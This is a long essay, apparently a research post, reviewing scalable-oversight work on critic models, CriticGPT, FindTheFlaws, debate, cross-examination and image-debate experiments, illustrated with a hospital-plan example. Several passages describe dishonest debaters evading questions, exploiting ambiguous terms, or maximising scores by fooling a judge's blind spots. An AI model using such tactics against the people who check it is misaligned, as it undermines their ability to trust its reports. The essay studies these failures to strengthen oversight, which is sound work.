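In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticize summaries. Labelers got a passage of up to about 3,000 words and a summary of one aspect of it. They were asked to write as many criticisms as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. In half of the conditions they also saw eight criticisms by a model that had the whole passage. Some of the summaries contained a planted flaw that its author had tried to make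 hard to detect. Labelers found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help.

The help didn't seem to make the labelers gullible. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labelers had help and 73% when they didn't. Valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. Most of the gain came from minor points, and labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

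Saunders and colleagues also found that models were better at rating an answer as flawed than at writing a criticism that explains the flaw to a person, and they found no clear sign that larger models closed the gap. A critic may therefore have the information that something is wrong and still not put it into words, which is another reason not to read much into its silence.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code. It quotes passages from the code and comments on each, so it literally chooses passages for the judge. For training and testing, contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They could run an earlier critic on the altered code, and were told to make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

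CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who took about 50 minutes per review. On code with natural errors, raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones 63% of the time. A human had already caught each of those errors once, which makes them an easy test in some respects.

The critics raised many more false alarms than people did. Reviews with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented or trivial one. To adjust this tradeoff, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 candidate reviews and picked the best according to a learned quality score plus a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus gave longer reviews, but they didn't know which bonus size was best for the people who would use the reviews. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's reviews produced fewer false alarms than the model alone and caught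 similar numbers of bugs.

These contractors often deleted the model's comments but rarely added their own. So people are decent at filtering what a critic shows them, but they do little to make up for what it leaves out.

In another test, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the criticism in hand, and 24% of these reviews confirmed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without help, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Part of the difference is probably that the critic picked out the more suspicious answers, which is useful in itself.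 However, about three quarters of the flags didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested whether critics find the right flaw or only detect that one exists. The dataset contains long-form solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban (a constructed language), and experts marked the errors. A model first had to say whether a solution was correct or flawed. If it was flawed, the model also had to identify the error the experts had found, and another model compared the two descriptions. The table gives the best result of any model on each set.

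| Material | Correct or flawed? (F1) | Named the right error | Comparison for naming the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | 79% (o3, given the correct solution too) |
| Applied theorems | 0.87 | 87% | 91% (o3, given the correct solution too) |
| Arguments about code | 0.97 | 77% | 60% (human experts) |
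| Arguments about code with the right verdict for wrong reasons | not scored | 40% | 26% (human experts) |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% (one expert) |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% (three clinicians voting) |

F1 combines the share of correct solutions the model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are right. An F1 score can overstate how well the model checks solutions. On the science questions, half of the solutions were flawed, so a program that always answered "correct" would score 0.67.

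The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the gap between detecting an error and naming it may well persist. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones and clearly worse at naming the error. A judge with a limited window can't do much with a critic that only says that something is wrong with the plan. o3 found more of the errors when it had the correct solution next to the flawed one, but nobody has a correct version of the hospital plan to compare.

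The most worrying figure in the table is the 40% for arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. Both models and human annotators often missed subtle errors in these arguments. But the experts didn't agree with each other much, so some of the "errors" may be a matter of opinion.

All three studies used short artifacts. The solutions in the law, surgery and Lojban sets, for example, are 10 to 13 sentences long. McAleese and colleagues note that their code was short and confined to single files, and that they did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. The flaws also came mostly from people or from models that weren't trying to hide anything from a checker. The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), suggests using adversarial training to produce flaws like those of a system trying to evade detection. So the studies support the claim that a critic who has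 the whole text helps a judge, but they don't directly test defect (b) at the length of a real plan.

### Agents that search a long text

The best evidence on long texts comes from agents that answer questions rather than look for flaws. Besides the task with pairs of entries, Zhang and colleagues tested their recursive language models, which search a text by writing programs, on 150 questions about collections of 1,000 documents and on multiple-choice questions about codebases. Each collection has 6 to 11 million tokens, far too many for GPT-5 to read at once. Each question about the documents requires information from several of them, so the relevant passages are few and far apart, like sections 7 and 48. The scores below are for GPT-5, out of 100.

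| Method | 1,000 documents | Codebases | Pairs of entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reads in order and summarizes when full | 70.5 | 58.0 | 0.1 |
| Has a keyword-search tool | 51.0 | 22.0 | 24.7 |
| Writes programs to search the text | 88.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Writes programs and can send pieces to a second model | 91.3 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

On the documents, choosing passages clearly beat summarizing, even without the second model, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because a much smaller model wrote the summaries to save money. The agent in the last row cost 99 cents per question on average. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the smaller GPT-5-mini read everything would have cost $1.50 to $2.75, so the agent must have skipped a lot. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did even better on the documents (94.0) when it could search them in a file, but scored only 4.8 on pairs. If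 a few passages are enough to answer a question, any competent searcher with access to the text can do well. On the pairs task, nearly all of the text matters, and the second model's reading made a real difference.

The searching agent isn't quite the informed agent of the theorem, because it may never open most of the text. It starts with the text's length, a short piece of its beginning and instructions for opening the rest, then chooses passages adaptively. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent's first way of splitting up the problem mattered a lot for the final result, although the agent often recovered from a bad start.

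Their agents also had occasional expensive runs in which they struggled to find an answer. Allowing sub-calls to make further sub-calls hurt the results of a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder, on several tasks, partly because its programs contained so many syntax errors. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output, long delays and much higher token use.

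Delegation is also limited by the context each call receives. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a method in which each call works in its own local context and returns only its answer to the call that started it. A call that reads only section 7 and returns "no problems" is therefore in the same position as a reviewer of a fixed chunk. Delegation helps with defect (b) only if the main agent puts sections 7 and 48 into the same call, or requests the ward dates from section 7 and the power cuts from section 48. The main agent could work out from section 7 that it should search the rest of the plan for power cuts, which a fixed partition doesn't allow. But if section 48 only mentions "isolating the supply to the east wing", a search for "power" will miss it, and the agent will report that it found nothing.

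## What an opponent adds to the choice of passages

In case (c), sections 7 and 31 of the hospital plan seem to leave a ward without nurses in June, but section 55 brings in agency nurses. A critic working alone has read section 55 too, but nobody rewards it for mentioning that section. In a debate, Alice defends the plan, and she wins by showing section 55.

The two set-ups differ in what the attacker has to establish. Let H be the judge's verdict on the sections in view, with H = 1 for "these really clash". A critic without an opponent succeeds if

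there is a pair x with H(x) = 1

In a debate, Bob succeeds only if

there is a pair x such that, for every further section y, H(x, y) = 1

In words, there is a pair of sections that no further passage reconciles. Sections 7 and 31 meet the critic's condition but fail Bob's, because adding section 55 changes the verdict to 0. Sections 7 and 48, under which the ward stays open without power, meet both conditions.

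With Alice's help, the judge can test Bob's condition with one window per alarm instead of a follow-up round of 29 or even 1,653 windows. But if she finds the passage that refutes a false alarm only four times out of five, a fifth of the false alarms still get through.

Alice's replies therefore help mostly with false alarms, since she won't point out a flaw that Bob has missed. They could also help indirectly to find real flaws. McAleese and colleagues found that longer reviews by a critic contained more real bugs but also more invented ones, so longer reviews would be more practical if a defender reliably refuted the invented ones. Training should also make Bob more careful, because he loses the game if he raises an alarm that Alice can answer.

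### The ladder from NP to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues order such claims by the number of moves. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that takes a question q and the debaters' statements and returns yes or no. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check within such a time limit. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes.

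| Moves | What the attacker has to establish | Class | In the hospital plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | H(q) | P | The judge decides from the question alone |
| 1 | There is an x with H(q, x) | NP | Two sections seem to clash |
| 2 | There is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) | Σ2P | Two sections clash and no third one reconciles them |
| 3 | There is an x such that, for all y, there is a z with H(q, x, y, z) | Σ3P | Whatever the defender shows, another section brings the clash back |
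| Any number up to a fixed power of the length of q | The same pattern, continued | PSPACE | A dispute that goes back and forth many times |

A lone critic makes only one move, and case (c) needs two. A third move would matter if section 58 cancelled the agency contract in mid-June. Alice would show section 55, and Bob would respond with section 58, which shows that the ward has no nurses after all.

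The main theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a fast judge so that optimal play in the debate solves the problem. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of "there is" and "for all" followed by a fast check. One debater chooses the values after "there is", and the other chooses those after "for all".

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, so Alice always finds section 55. It also assumes that the judge is slow but never makes an error, and that the designer can pick a judge that suits the problem, whereas a hospital has to work with the judge it has. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies. They think the results show that, in theory, the strength of the AI systems, rather than the judge, could limit what debate achieves.

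The classes are also a poor measure of what the hospital gains. There are 102,660 ways to combine a pair of sections with a third, and a computer could try them all, so the question in case (c) is formally in P. Complexity theory does not distinguish between a judge who reads 6,000 words and one who reads 68 million words to cover every triple. The ladder matters literally only when the number of possible arguments grows exponentially, as it does in Go.

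One part of the theory, the PSPACE result, still holds for a judge with a small window. Irving and colleagues imagine a 100-statement debate whose judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. The result holds if the statements aren't too long, just as an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and reading the final score. But they suspect that real people restricted in this way would be weaker judges or make more errors.

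### One path for the whole tree

If there are ten replies worth considering at each turn and a debate lasts six turns, there are a million possible debates, and the judge reads one of them. That debate can still be good evidence about the other 999,999 because opposing debaters chose it.

The agent who speaks last in a debate picks the best of ten possible closing statements, so if that agent loses, all ten would have lost. The agent who speaks second to last knows this and picks the statement that leaves the opponent worst off. The same reasoning works back to the first turn, so between perfect players, one debate gives the same result as examining the entire tree. If the path were random, a win would show only that one branch holds up.

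Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the best first move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players is evidence about that move. They also say an amateur who watches two professionals play a single game can make a reasonable guess about which is better. That is still a guess, and debate between imperfect agents has the same weakness. Irving and colleagues hope that agents who play nearly perfectly will be nearly honest, but admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

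Some arguments seem too long to check this way because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues handle these by having a debater state the conclusion of the first half and letting the opponent choose which half to dispute. Ten choices reduce an argument with 1,000 steps to a single step.

Bob's choice of subject is therefore informative to the hospital's judge. If the plan contained the open ward without power, a strong critic would have raised that instead of the nurses. How much the judge can conclude depends on the share of flaws Bob finds, as it did with a silent critic, and Alice's replies don't change that.

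### Committing to a claim first

Bob has to name his pair of sections before Alice answers. Suppose the plan has a second harmless clash, in which section 14 sends the pharmacy's stock ahead on 3 June and section 36 has the old pharmacy working until 10 June, but section 59 leaves a reserve behind. If Bob chooses first, he loses with either clash. If he chooses after Alice has shown one section, he always wins, because he can complain about the pharmacy when she shows section 55 and about the nurses when she shows section 59.

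Bob would then defend a much weaker claim, that every section fails to reconcile some apparent clash. This is true of nearly any long plan, even an excellent one. Alice could show both sections here, but a plan with 20 apparent clashes would soon fill the judge's window.

In the holiday debate described by Irving and colleagues, a debater may not switch to a new answer partway through. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice then says "Wait, no…Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. They acknowledge that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. The rule makes sense for agents that already use their best arguments, but it is more awkward for someone checking one particular plan, since Bob may discover the power cut halfway through an argument about nurses. The simplest remedy is to hold a second debate rather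 than relax the rule. In the image experiment of the 2018 paper, liars did much better when they didn't have to commit to their lie in advance.

Commitment also makes it possible to debate material that the judge doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and the other replies that it follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute to one inference, that a functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of another unique functor and left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can see that this follows. The attacker can't switch to rejecting another step, because by calling this the *first* mistake, the attacker has accepted everything before it.

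Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, with good reason. A debater might include a step that looks logical but isn't. Someone who doesn't know the words would struggle to notice, so the only safeguard is an opponent who points it out.

### The best holiday in two moves

The 2018 paper addresses the source of debate's advantage most directly when it compares debate to amplification. Irving and colleagues divide amplification into an Answerer, which answers questions, a Questioner, which produces the subquestions, and a Checker, which combines the answers. The Answerer is like one debater and the Checker is like the judge. In place of the second debater, amplification has the Questioner, which learns to imitate subquestions written by people rather than to beat an opponent.

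A person wants to find the best of 1,000 holiday destinations but can only compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names a destination, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the person compares them. Alice loses unless she names the best destination, so the debate needs two moves and one comparison. In amplification, the person asks for the best destination in each half of the list and compares the two answers, and each half is split again in the same way. That takes ten levels and 999 comparisons. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations, while the debate always takes two moves.

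The question "Is Bali better than Alaska?" would have exposed a bad answer immediately, but a person looking at 1,000 destinations has no reason to ask about Bali in particular. Irving gave the same explanation in a LessWrong comment and added that amplification seems mostly less adversarial because it relies on supervised learning.

Irving and colleagues point out that the advantage disappears if the Questioner also learns adversarially, with a reward for subquestions that help the Checker reveal inconsistencies in the Answerer's answers. Such a Questioner would learn to ask about Bali, and amplification would need only the same shallow depth.

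In the hospital example, a person who checks whether any two sections conflict by repeatedly halving the 1,770 pairs needs a tree 11 levels deep, with a pair of sections at the end of every branch. An adversarial Questioner can immediately ask how section 48 affects the ward that section 7 keeps open. The gain comes from rewarding an agent for exposing another agent's error, and debate is only one way to do that. If debate beats fixed chunks or amplification with human-written subquestions, the result may therefore be evidence for adversarial selection in general.

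This is an informal argument of a few paragraphs about idealized agents, without experimental support. It also depends somewhat on what is called a debate, since an Answerer and a Questioner with opposite rewards, working in front of a human Checker, are already close to one. Irving and colleagues say that the remaining differences, such as whether feedback comes after each step or after the whole game, can be adjusted in either direction.

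A critic rewarded for finding flaws already has the adversarial Questioner's advantage, because it works against the claim that the plan is sound. But no agent works against the critic's claims. So the holiday example explains why an attacker finds sections 7 and 48 quickly, but it doesn't explain who shows section 55.

### Cross-examination

Alice's answers may also be evasive. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe debates they ran at OpenAI in 2019, in which human debaters argued about tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The goal was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them,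 or steer the conversation back to the strongest part of the argument.

They tried having the debaters pick one disputed claim and argue only about that in the next round. This exposed a problem with ambiguous words. Case (f), the promise about "essential services", shows how it works. Suppose Alice argues:

1. The plan never stops essential services.
2. Therefore intensive care never stops.

Under the plan's definitions, intensive care no longer counts as essential, so the first statement is true but the second doesn't follow from it. In the ordinary sense, the second would follow, but the first is false. If Bob attacks the first statement, Alice says she meant the plan's definition, and if he attacks the second, she says she meant the ordinary sense. In the physics debates, the ambiguous phrase was "the displacement of the iceberg", which could include or exclude the air inside it.

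Cross-examination is meant to stop this:

1. Whenever a debater writes something, the system can later restore a copy of that debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. The copy answers without knowing anything that has happened since, so it can't tell which part of the argument is now under attack.
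4. The opponent may repeat the question a moderate number of times, for example ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
5. The question and answer appear in the debate in place of an argument.

Bob asks copies of Alice whether "essential services" in her first statement includes intensive care. If they say yes, he attacks the first statement with the sections that redefine the term. If they say no, he attacks the second. If they disagree with each other, he shows the judge the contradiction. If they refuse to give a straight answer, he can show the judge that too, and Alice will struggle to use the claim later. The copies can't communicate, so the only safe policy for Alice is to settle on one complete story at the start and stick to it. If that story is false, its error is in a definite place. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchanges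 that Bob quotes.

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can be far too long for any judge to read. They sketch the argument with a computation of 2^n steps whose state at any step is too big to fit in the debate. Alice claims a false final state and describes the halfway state in vague terms. So many precise states fit her description that Bob can't tell which half of the computation to dispute. With cross-examination, he can ask copies of Alice for single bits of the state at any step. If the copies all answer from one fixed version of the computation, he can trace it to a single wrong step, where the judge needs to check only a few bits. The sketch assumes that Bob knows everything Alice knows and can predict what her copies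 will say.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* lists debate with cross-examination separately from plain debate, and notes that plain debate reaches only a lower class without optimal play. When checking a finished artifact, cross-examination probably helps less than the difference in complexity class suggests. The plan is a fixed text and software can verify every quotation, so the wording of sections 7 and 48 can't change during the debate. Cross-examination constrains what the debaters say about the plan, which matters most when they disagree about the meaning of a term or about reasoning that isn't in the text.

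Barnes and colleagues write that the method seemed promising in several practical examples, but give no success rate. They also think the game may have no stable solution, because Alice's copies try to agree with each other while staying unpredictable to Bob, who is a copy of the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates can't coordinate in secret and lose unless they make the same move. People can't be copied, so for human debaters the team proposed substitutes, such as a partner who leaves the room and later answers from the notes made up to that point. They hadn't tested this version. In the comments, a reader suggested letting a team win outright when the opposing partners' answers differ, then noticed that a sufficiently obscure question could make honest partners' answers differ too.

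Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater can find the error in a long argument, a problem Barnes and Christiano took up next in *Debate update*. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, that is designed to avoid this problem but drops counterarguments altogether. The institute lists as an open problem how to bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without losing the protocol's advantages. So for now, there is some tension between using replies to restore context and coping with very long arguments.

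### Whether the question has to split up well

Zooming in on one disputed step works only if the large question can be broken into steps that the judge can check. Researchers call the idea that hard questions can be broken down this way *factored cognition*. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski argued that debate might not depend on this idea, and he and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, discussed the point at length in the comments.

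Shah distinguished a strong and a weak version of the idea. In the strong version, a person can answer any question directly or split it into subquestions and combine the answers correctly. In the weak version, some tree of subquestions exists that a person could verify step by step, even if only the debaters could have come up with it. Amplification needs the strong version, while debate needs the weak one and debaters who can find the tree. The holiday example fits the weak version, because the person would never have thought of Bali but can recognize that it is better.

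Demski started from a different assumption, that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of why it is bad. A bad defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on. On this view, the purpose of debate is to correct a judge who is easily fooled. In his example, a judge approves any travel route that the AI calls "democratic" without checking the distances, but sees the mistake once someone explains it. Case (c) looks much the same, since two sections mislead the judge and a third corrects it, without anyone breaking "is this plan fit to carry out?" into subquestions. Demski's judge also evaluates each statement on its merits, whereas Barnes and colleagues tell their judges to assume that one of the debaters is completely honest.

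However, Demski's argument naturally covers only NP-like problems, where a short explanation can be enough to establish the answer. Catching defect (d), the wrong total, would require the halving game, in which the judge accepts large subtotals until somebody challenges them.

Demski worried that a losing debater should keep lying in case the debate ends before the opponent can reply. If a convincing reply earns 1 point, a refuted one loses 1 point, and there is some chance p that the debate ends before the refutation, then a lie that the opponent would always refute earns 1 − (1 − p) = p points on average. He proposed a penalty of 2 points, which makes the average 2p − 1, a loss as long as p is below one half. The game is then no longer zero-sum.

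Shah objected that this penalty also deters honest debaters. If the first debater lies and is likely to answer a refutation with another convincing lie, the second does better by conceding. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", since refuting a lie is worthwhile only if the chance of a successful dishonest comeback is below 50%. Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing reply, including the honest ones, no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable outcome, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski accepted this too, and conceded that his scoring rule helps only under odd assumptions, which make debate look hopeless anyway.

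Shah also backed away from his claim that Demski's assumption implies the weak version of factored cognition. He had argued that one can build a tree from the best reply to an argument, the best reply to that reply, and so on. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If the correct answer is fish, no argument could establish that today, so no tree supports it. Shah explained that by a correct answer he meant one whose supporting arguments eventually have no defeaters, and agreed that with this definition his result had little to do with factored cognition.

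They nearly agreed on what debate needs. Bad arguments must have explanations that the judge can follow, and at least some good arguments must have no convincing reply. Demski hesitated to assume the second condition. He thought it safer to suppose that a clever enough adversary can find a convincing reply to anything, and to hope that honest replies are easier to find during training. Spelling this out somewhat reduced his confidence in debate.

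This matters even for the nurses. After Alice shows section 55, Bob could quote a spending limit on agency staff that applies only to the kitchens, and Alice would have to show that too. Another commenter pointed out that, besides a simple explanation of the error, the judge needs to see that it applies to the argument in question. Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement to find out whether debates settle down. If every new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate isn't working. In case (c), the judge should think the plan is broken after sections 7 and 31, change their mind after section 55, and keep that opinion whatever Bob quotes next.

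## Image experiments on chosen evidence, random evidence and an opponent

Debate theory assumes that both players play perfectly. Nobody can arrange that for a hospital plan, but it is nearly possible with small images because a computer can search through the possible moves. The players also cannot fake a revealed pixel. The experimenters know the right answer for every image, and they can keep the amount of evidence the judge sees fixed while changing only who picks it.

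### Two opponents and a few pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2018 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognize digits from a few non-black pixels picked at random. It got 48.2% of the digits right from 4 pixels and 59.4% from 6.

Two agents who saw the whole image played against each other in front of this judge, one claiming the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns uncovering one non-black pixel at a time, and the agent whose digit the judge scored higher won. The agents used no language and had no training. They searched ahead with 10,000 trial games per move and could consult the judge's scores freely. The honest agent got credit for an image only if it beat all nine false digits.

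In a harder version, the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit. The judge chose from all ten digits, and the liar won if the judge chose a wrong one. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the honest agent's win rates, averaged over which agent moved first.

| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar doesn't commit | Debate, liar commits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
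| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column, which people usually quote, isn't quite comparable to the first. When the liar commits, the honest agent plays a separate game against each lie and can pick pixels that rule out that particular digit. Without commitment, a single set of pixels has to make the true digit outrank all nine others, as random pixels must. The fairer comparison is therefore between random pixels and debate without commitment, where debate gains 11.5 points with 4 pixels and 15.0 points with 6, instead of 37.0 and 29.5. The honest agent also did better when it moved second. With 4 pixels and no commitment, it won 68.4% of the time going second but only 51.0% going first, which is hardly better than random pixels.

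The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly evenly over the digits, whereas the successful lies in the 6-pixel debates clustered on 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that agents may uncover only non-black pixels, which prevented an honest agent from proving that a digit is not an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. Debaters who can only quote a text have a similar problem, because they can't quote a missing passage. If the hospital plan never arranges cover for the nurses, Bob can only assert this, and the judge has to infer it from Alice's failure to produce such a passage.

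The 2018 experiment has no condition in which a single agent picks the pixels. The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% therefore shows that debate beats random evidence, but not that the opponent was necessary. An early replication on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, got comparable results. *my personal research agenda version 1*, a LessWrong post, describes a version with a single agent, which reached about 90%, compared with about 95% for debate. The post presents this as evidence that debate provides better "optimization pressure" in training. The LessWrong study of August 2026 on small images uses the same design with more controls, and those controls change what the five-point gap seems to mean.

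### Adding a single agent

The 2026 study divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge 4 of them, a choice called a *mask*. There are 58,905 possible masks. The researchers used three image sets with ten classes each: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour photographs. They also made a "whitened" version of each set, in which all the information is in how the pixels relate to each other, so a classifier that only adds up pixel values would do no better than chance. These versions are about as close as the experiments come to a flaw that shows only when the judge sees two passages together.

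In consultancy, one agent, here called Alice, names a class and shows the judge the 4 cells that best support it. In debate, Alice names a class, and she and Bob each pick 2 of the 4 cells, either alternating one cell at a time (four turns) or picking both cells at once (two turns). In both protocols, Alice names whichever class will end up with the highest score, without trying to be truthful, so the honesty of her claim depends on the judge and, in debate, on Bob.

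The researchers measured two kinds of accuracy:

- *Selection accuracy* is how often the class that Alice names is the true one.
- *Judge accuracy* is how often the judge's own top choice is the true one after seeing the evidence.

They treat selection accuracy as the main measure because they see debate as a way to train Alice, whose answers people would then use without holding a debate. Judge accuracy matters at least as much to someone checking one finished hospital plan, since that person acts on the verdict.

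The study also uses two kinds of judge. A *frozen* judge learns to classify images from random masks and never changes afterwards, like the 2018 judge. A *trained* judge keeps learning from the protocol's plays, so it can adapt to chosen evidence.

### A judge who expects random evidence

With a frozen judge, the researchers could compute perfect play exactly by working backwards from every possible ending. The table compares selection accuracy under perfect play with the accuracy of a network that sees the whole image, of the judge on a single random mask, and of picking the class with the highest average score over all 58,905 masks.

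| Images | Whole image | One random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Debate, four turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 99.2% | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 99.7% | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 97.0% | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 70.9% | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
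| Photographs, whitened | 69.6% | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points across the two-turn and four-turn games. But averaging over all masks does about as well as debate without any informed agent, so debate's lead over consultancy isn't clear evidence for using an opponent. In chunk review, the equivalent would be to check every possible window and average the results.

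A single perfect agent does worse than this average on every set. The judge was trained on random masks and misjudges some unusual ones, which an agent that searches every class and mask for the highest score tends to find. On whitened clothing, this pushed accuracy below what the judge gets from one random mask. Careful choice isn't harmful in itself, because an agent given the whole-image network's answer could pick the mask that best conveyed it and bring the judge close to that network's accuracy on every set. Four cells can therefore hold the evidence needed to settle the question, but an agent that only maximizes its score often shows other cells.

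The averaging baseline can use far fewer than 58,905 readings per image with little loss. In a later run on whitened clothing images, averaging 256 random masks gave 64.4%, and averaging all of them gave 64.6%. Debate still takes less work for the judge, who reads only one mask, but the debating agents have to know how the judge would react to a very large number of masks.

### Turning the agents' strength up and down

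The researchers then varied how well the agents played by using *quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016), which rank their options from best to worst and pick one at random from the top part of the list. A quantilizer that uses only the best option is an ordinary maximizer, and one that uses the whole list chooses at random. One that picks from the top 1% can't choose any option more than 100 times as often as chance would, so it can't rely on one rare mask that fools the judge.

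In consultancy, Alice named the class that did best on average over her top masks and showed the judge one of those masks, picked at random. In debate, both players picked each move at random from their best few. The players did not quantilize the choice of class, since picking a class at random would only have added wrong answers to the results.

As the consultant got stronger, its selection accuracy fell almost steadily on all six sets, with total drops ranging from 3.1 points on ordinary digits to 22.8 on whitened digits. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level, and at full strength it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above the average over all masks. At the best strength shared by both debaters, debate beat that average by 2.9 points on whitened clothing, 1.9 on ordinary digits and less than one point on the other four sets.

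Judge accuracy, however, first rose and then fell on five of the six sets as the consultant got stronger. It rose because better-chosen cells are more informative, and fell as the consultant began to exploit the judge's mistakes. The peak came 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. This is probably the clearest picture of informed selection without an opponent in any of these experiments.

With each protocol at its best strength, consultancy had the higher judge accuracy on four of the six sets, and debate led on the other two by at most 1.2 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, because Bob picks half of the cells only to lower the score of Alice's class. With only 4 cells, that leaves the judge little to go on. The researchers suggest giving Alice three cells and Bob one, but they haven't tried it.

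Varying the two debaters' strength separately showed that a stronger Bob made Alice's claims slightly more honest but lowered the judge's accuracy, while a stronger Alice raised the judge's accuracy. A stronger opponent can therefore make Alice a better source but the debate harder to judge, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on the verdict rather than on Alice.

### Judges who learn how the game works

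Irving and colleagues kept their judge fixed. They argued that training it along with the agents would be a particularly bad test, because that requires knowing the truth during the game, and debate is meant to work without it. The 2026 researchers trained their judge because debate theory describes a judge who is limited only in computing power and isn't easily fooled. If debate wins only when the judge has uncorrected blind spots, it may be compensating for them, and the theory remains untested.

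Both arguments seem right to me, but for different purposes. A fixed judge is closer to a hospital manager who has never seen a debate, and a trained judge is better for finding out why debate works. The researchers concede that their trained judge isn't realistic. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a precedent with language models, in which judges practised on a fixed population of debaters, using questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

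In the 2026 study, the agents chose their best play against the judge after each of its updates, and the judge then learned from the true label. Searching every play would have been too slow, so the agents sampled plays. Every protocol used 1,296 judge evaluations per image. The consultant scored 1,296 random masks and kept the best. In the two-turn debate, Alice considered 36 pairs of cells and Bob considered 36 replies to each. In the four-turn debate, each player considered 6 cells per turn.

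The researchers tried three rules for what Bob is playing for:

- **Asymmetric.** Bob names no class and simply tries to lower the judge's score for Alice's. He is a pure critic and has nothing to defend.
- **Symmetric.** Bob names a class right after Alice, and each tries to get the higher score. He may name the same class as she did.
- **Last.** Bob names a class only after all 4 cells are visible.

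Each debate judge also had a *shuffled control*, a separately trained judge that saw the 4 selected cells in random order and so couldn't tell which player had revealed each one. If the debate judge does better than its control, it benefits from knowing which player revealed which cells.

The table gives judge accuracy when the judge also sees the classes the agents have named. Selection accuracy was almost identical throughout.

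| Protocol | Digits | Digits, shuffled | Clothing, whitened | Clothing, shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | 94.42% | – | 75.46% | – |
| Two turns, asymmetric | 93.34% | 94.07% | 75.26% | 75.87% |
| Two turns, symmetric | 94.02% | 93.32% | 76.10% | 74.30% |
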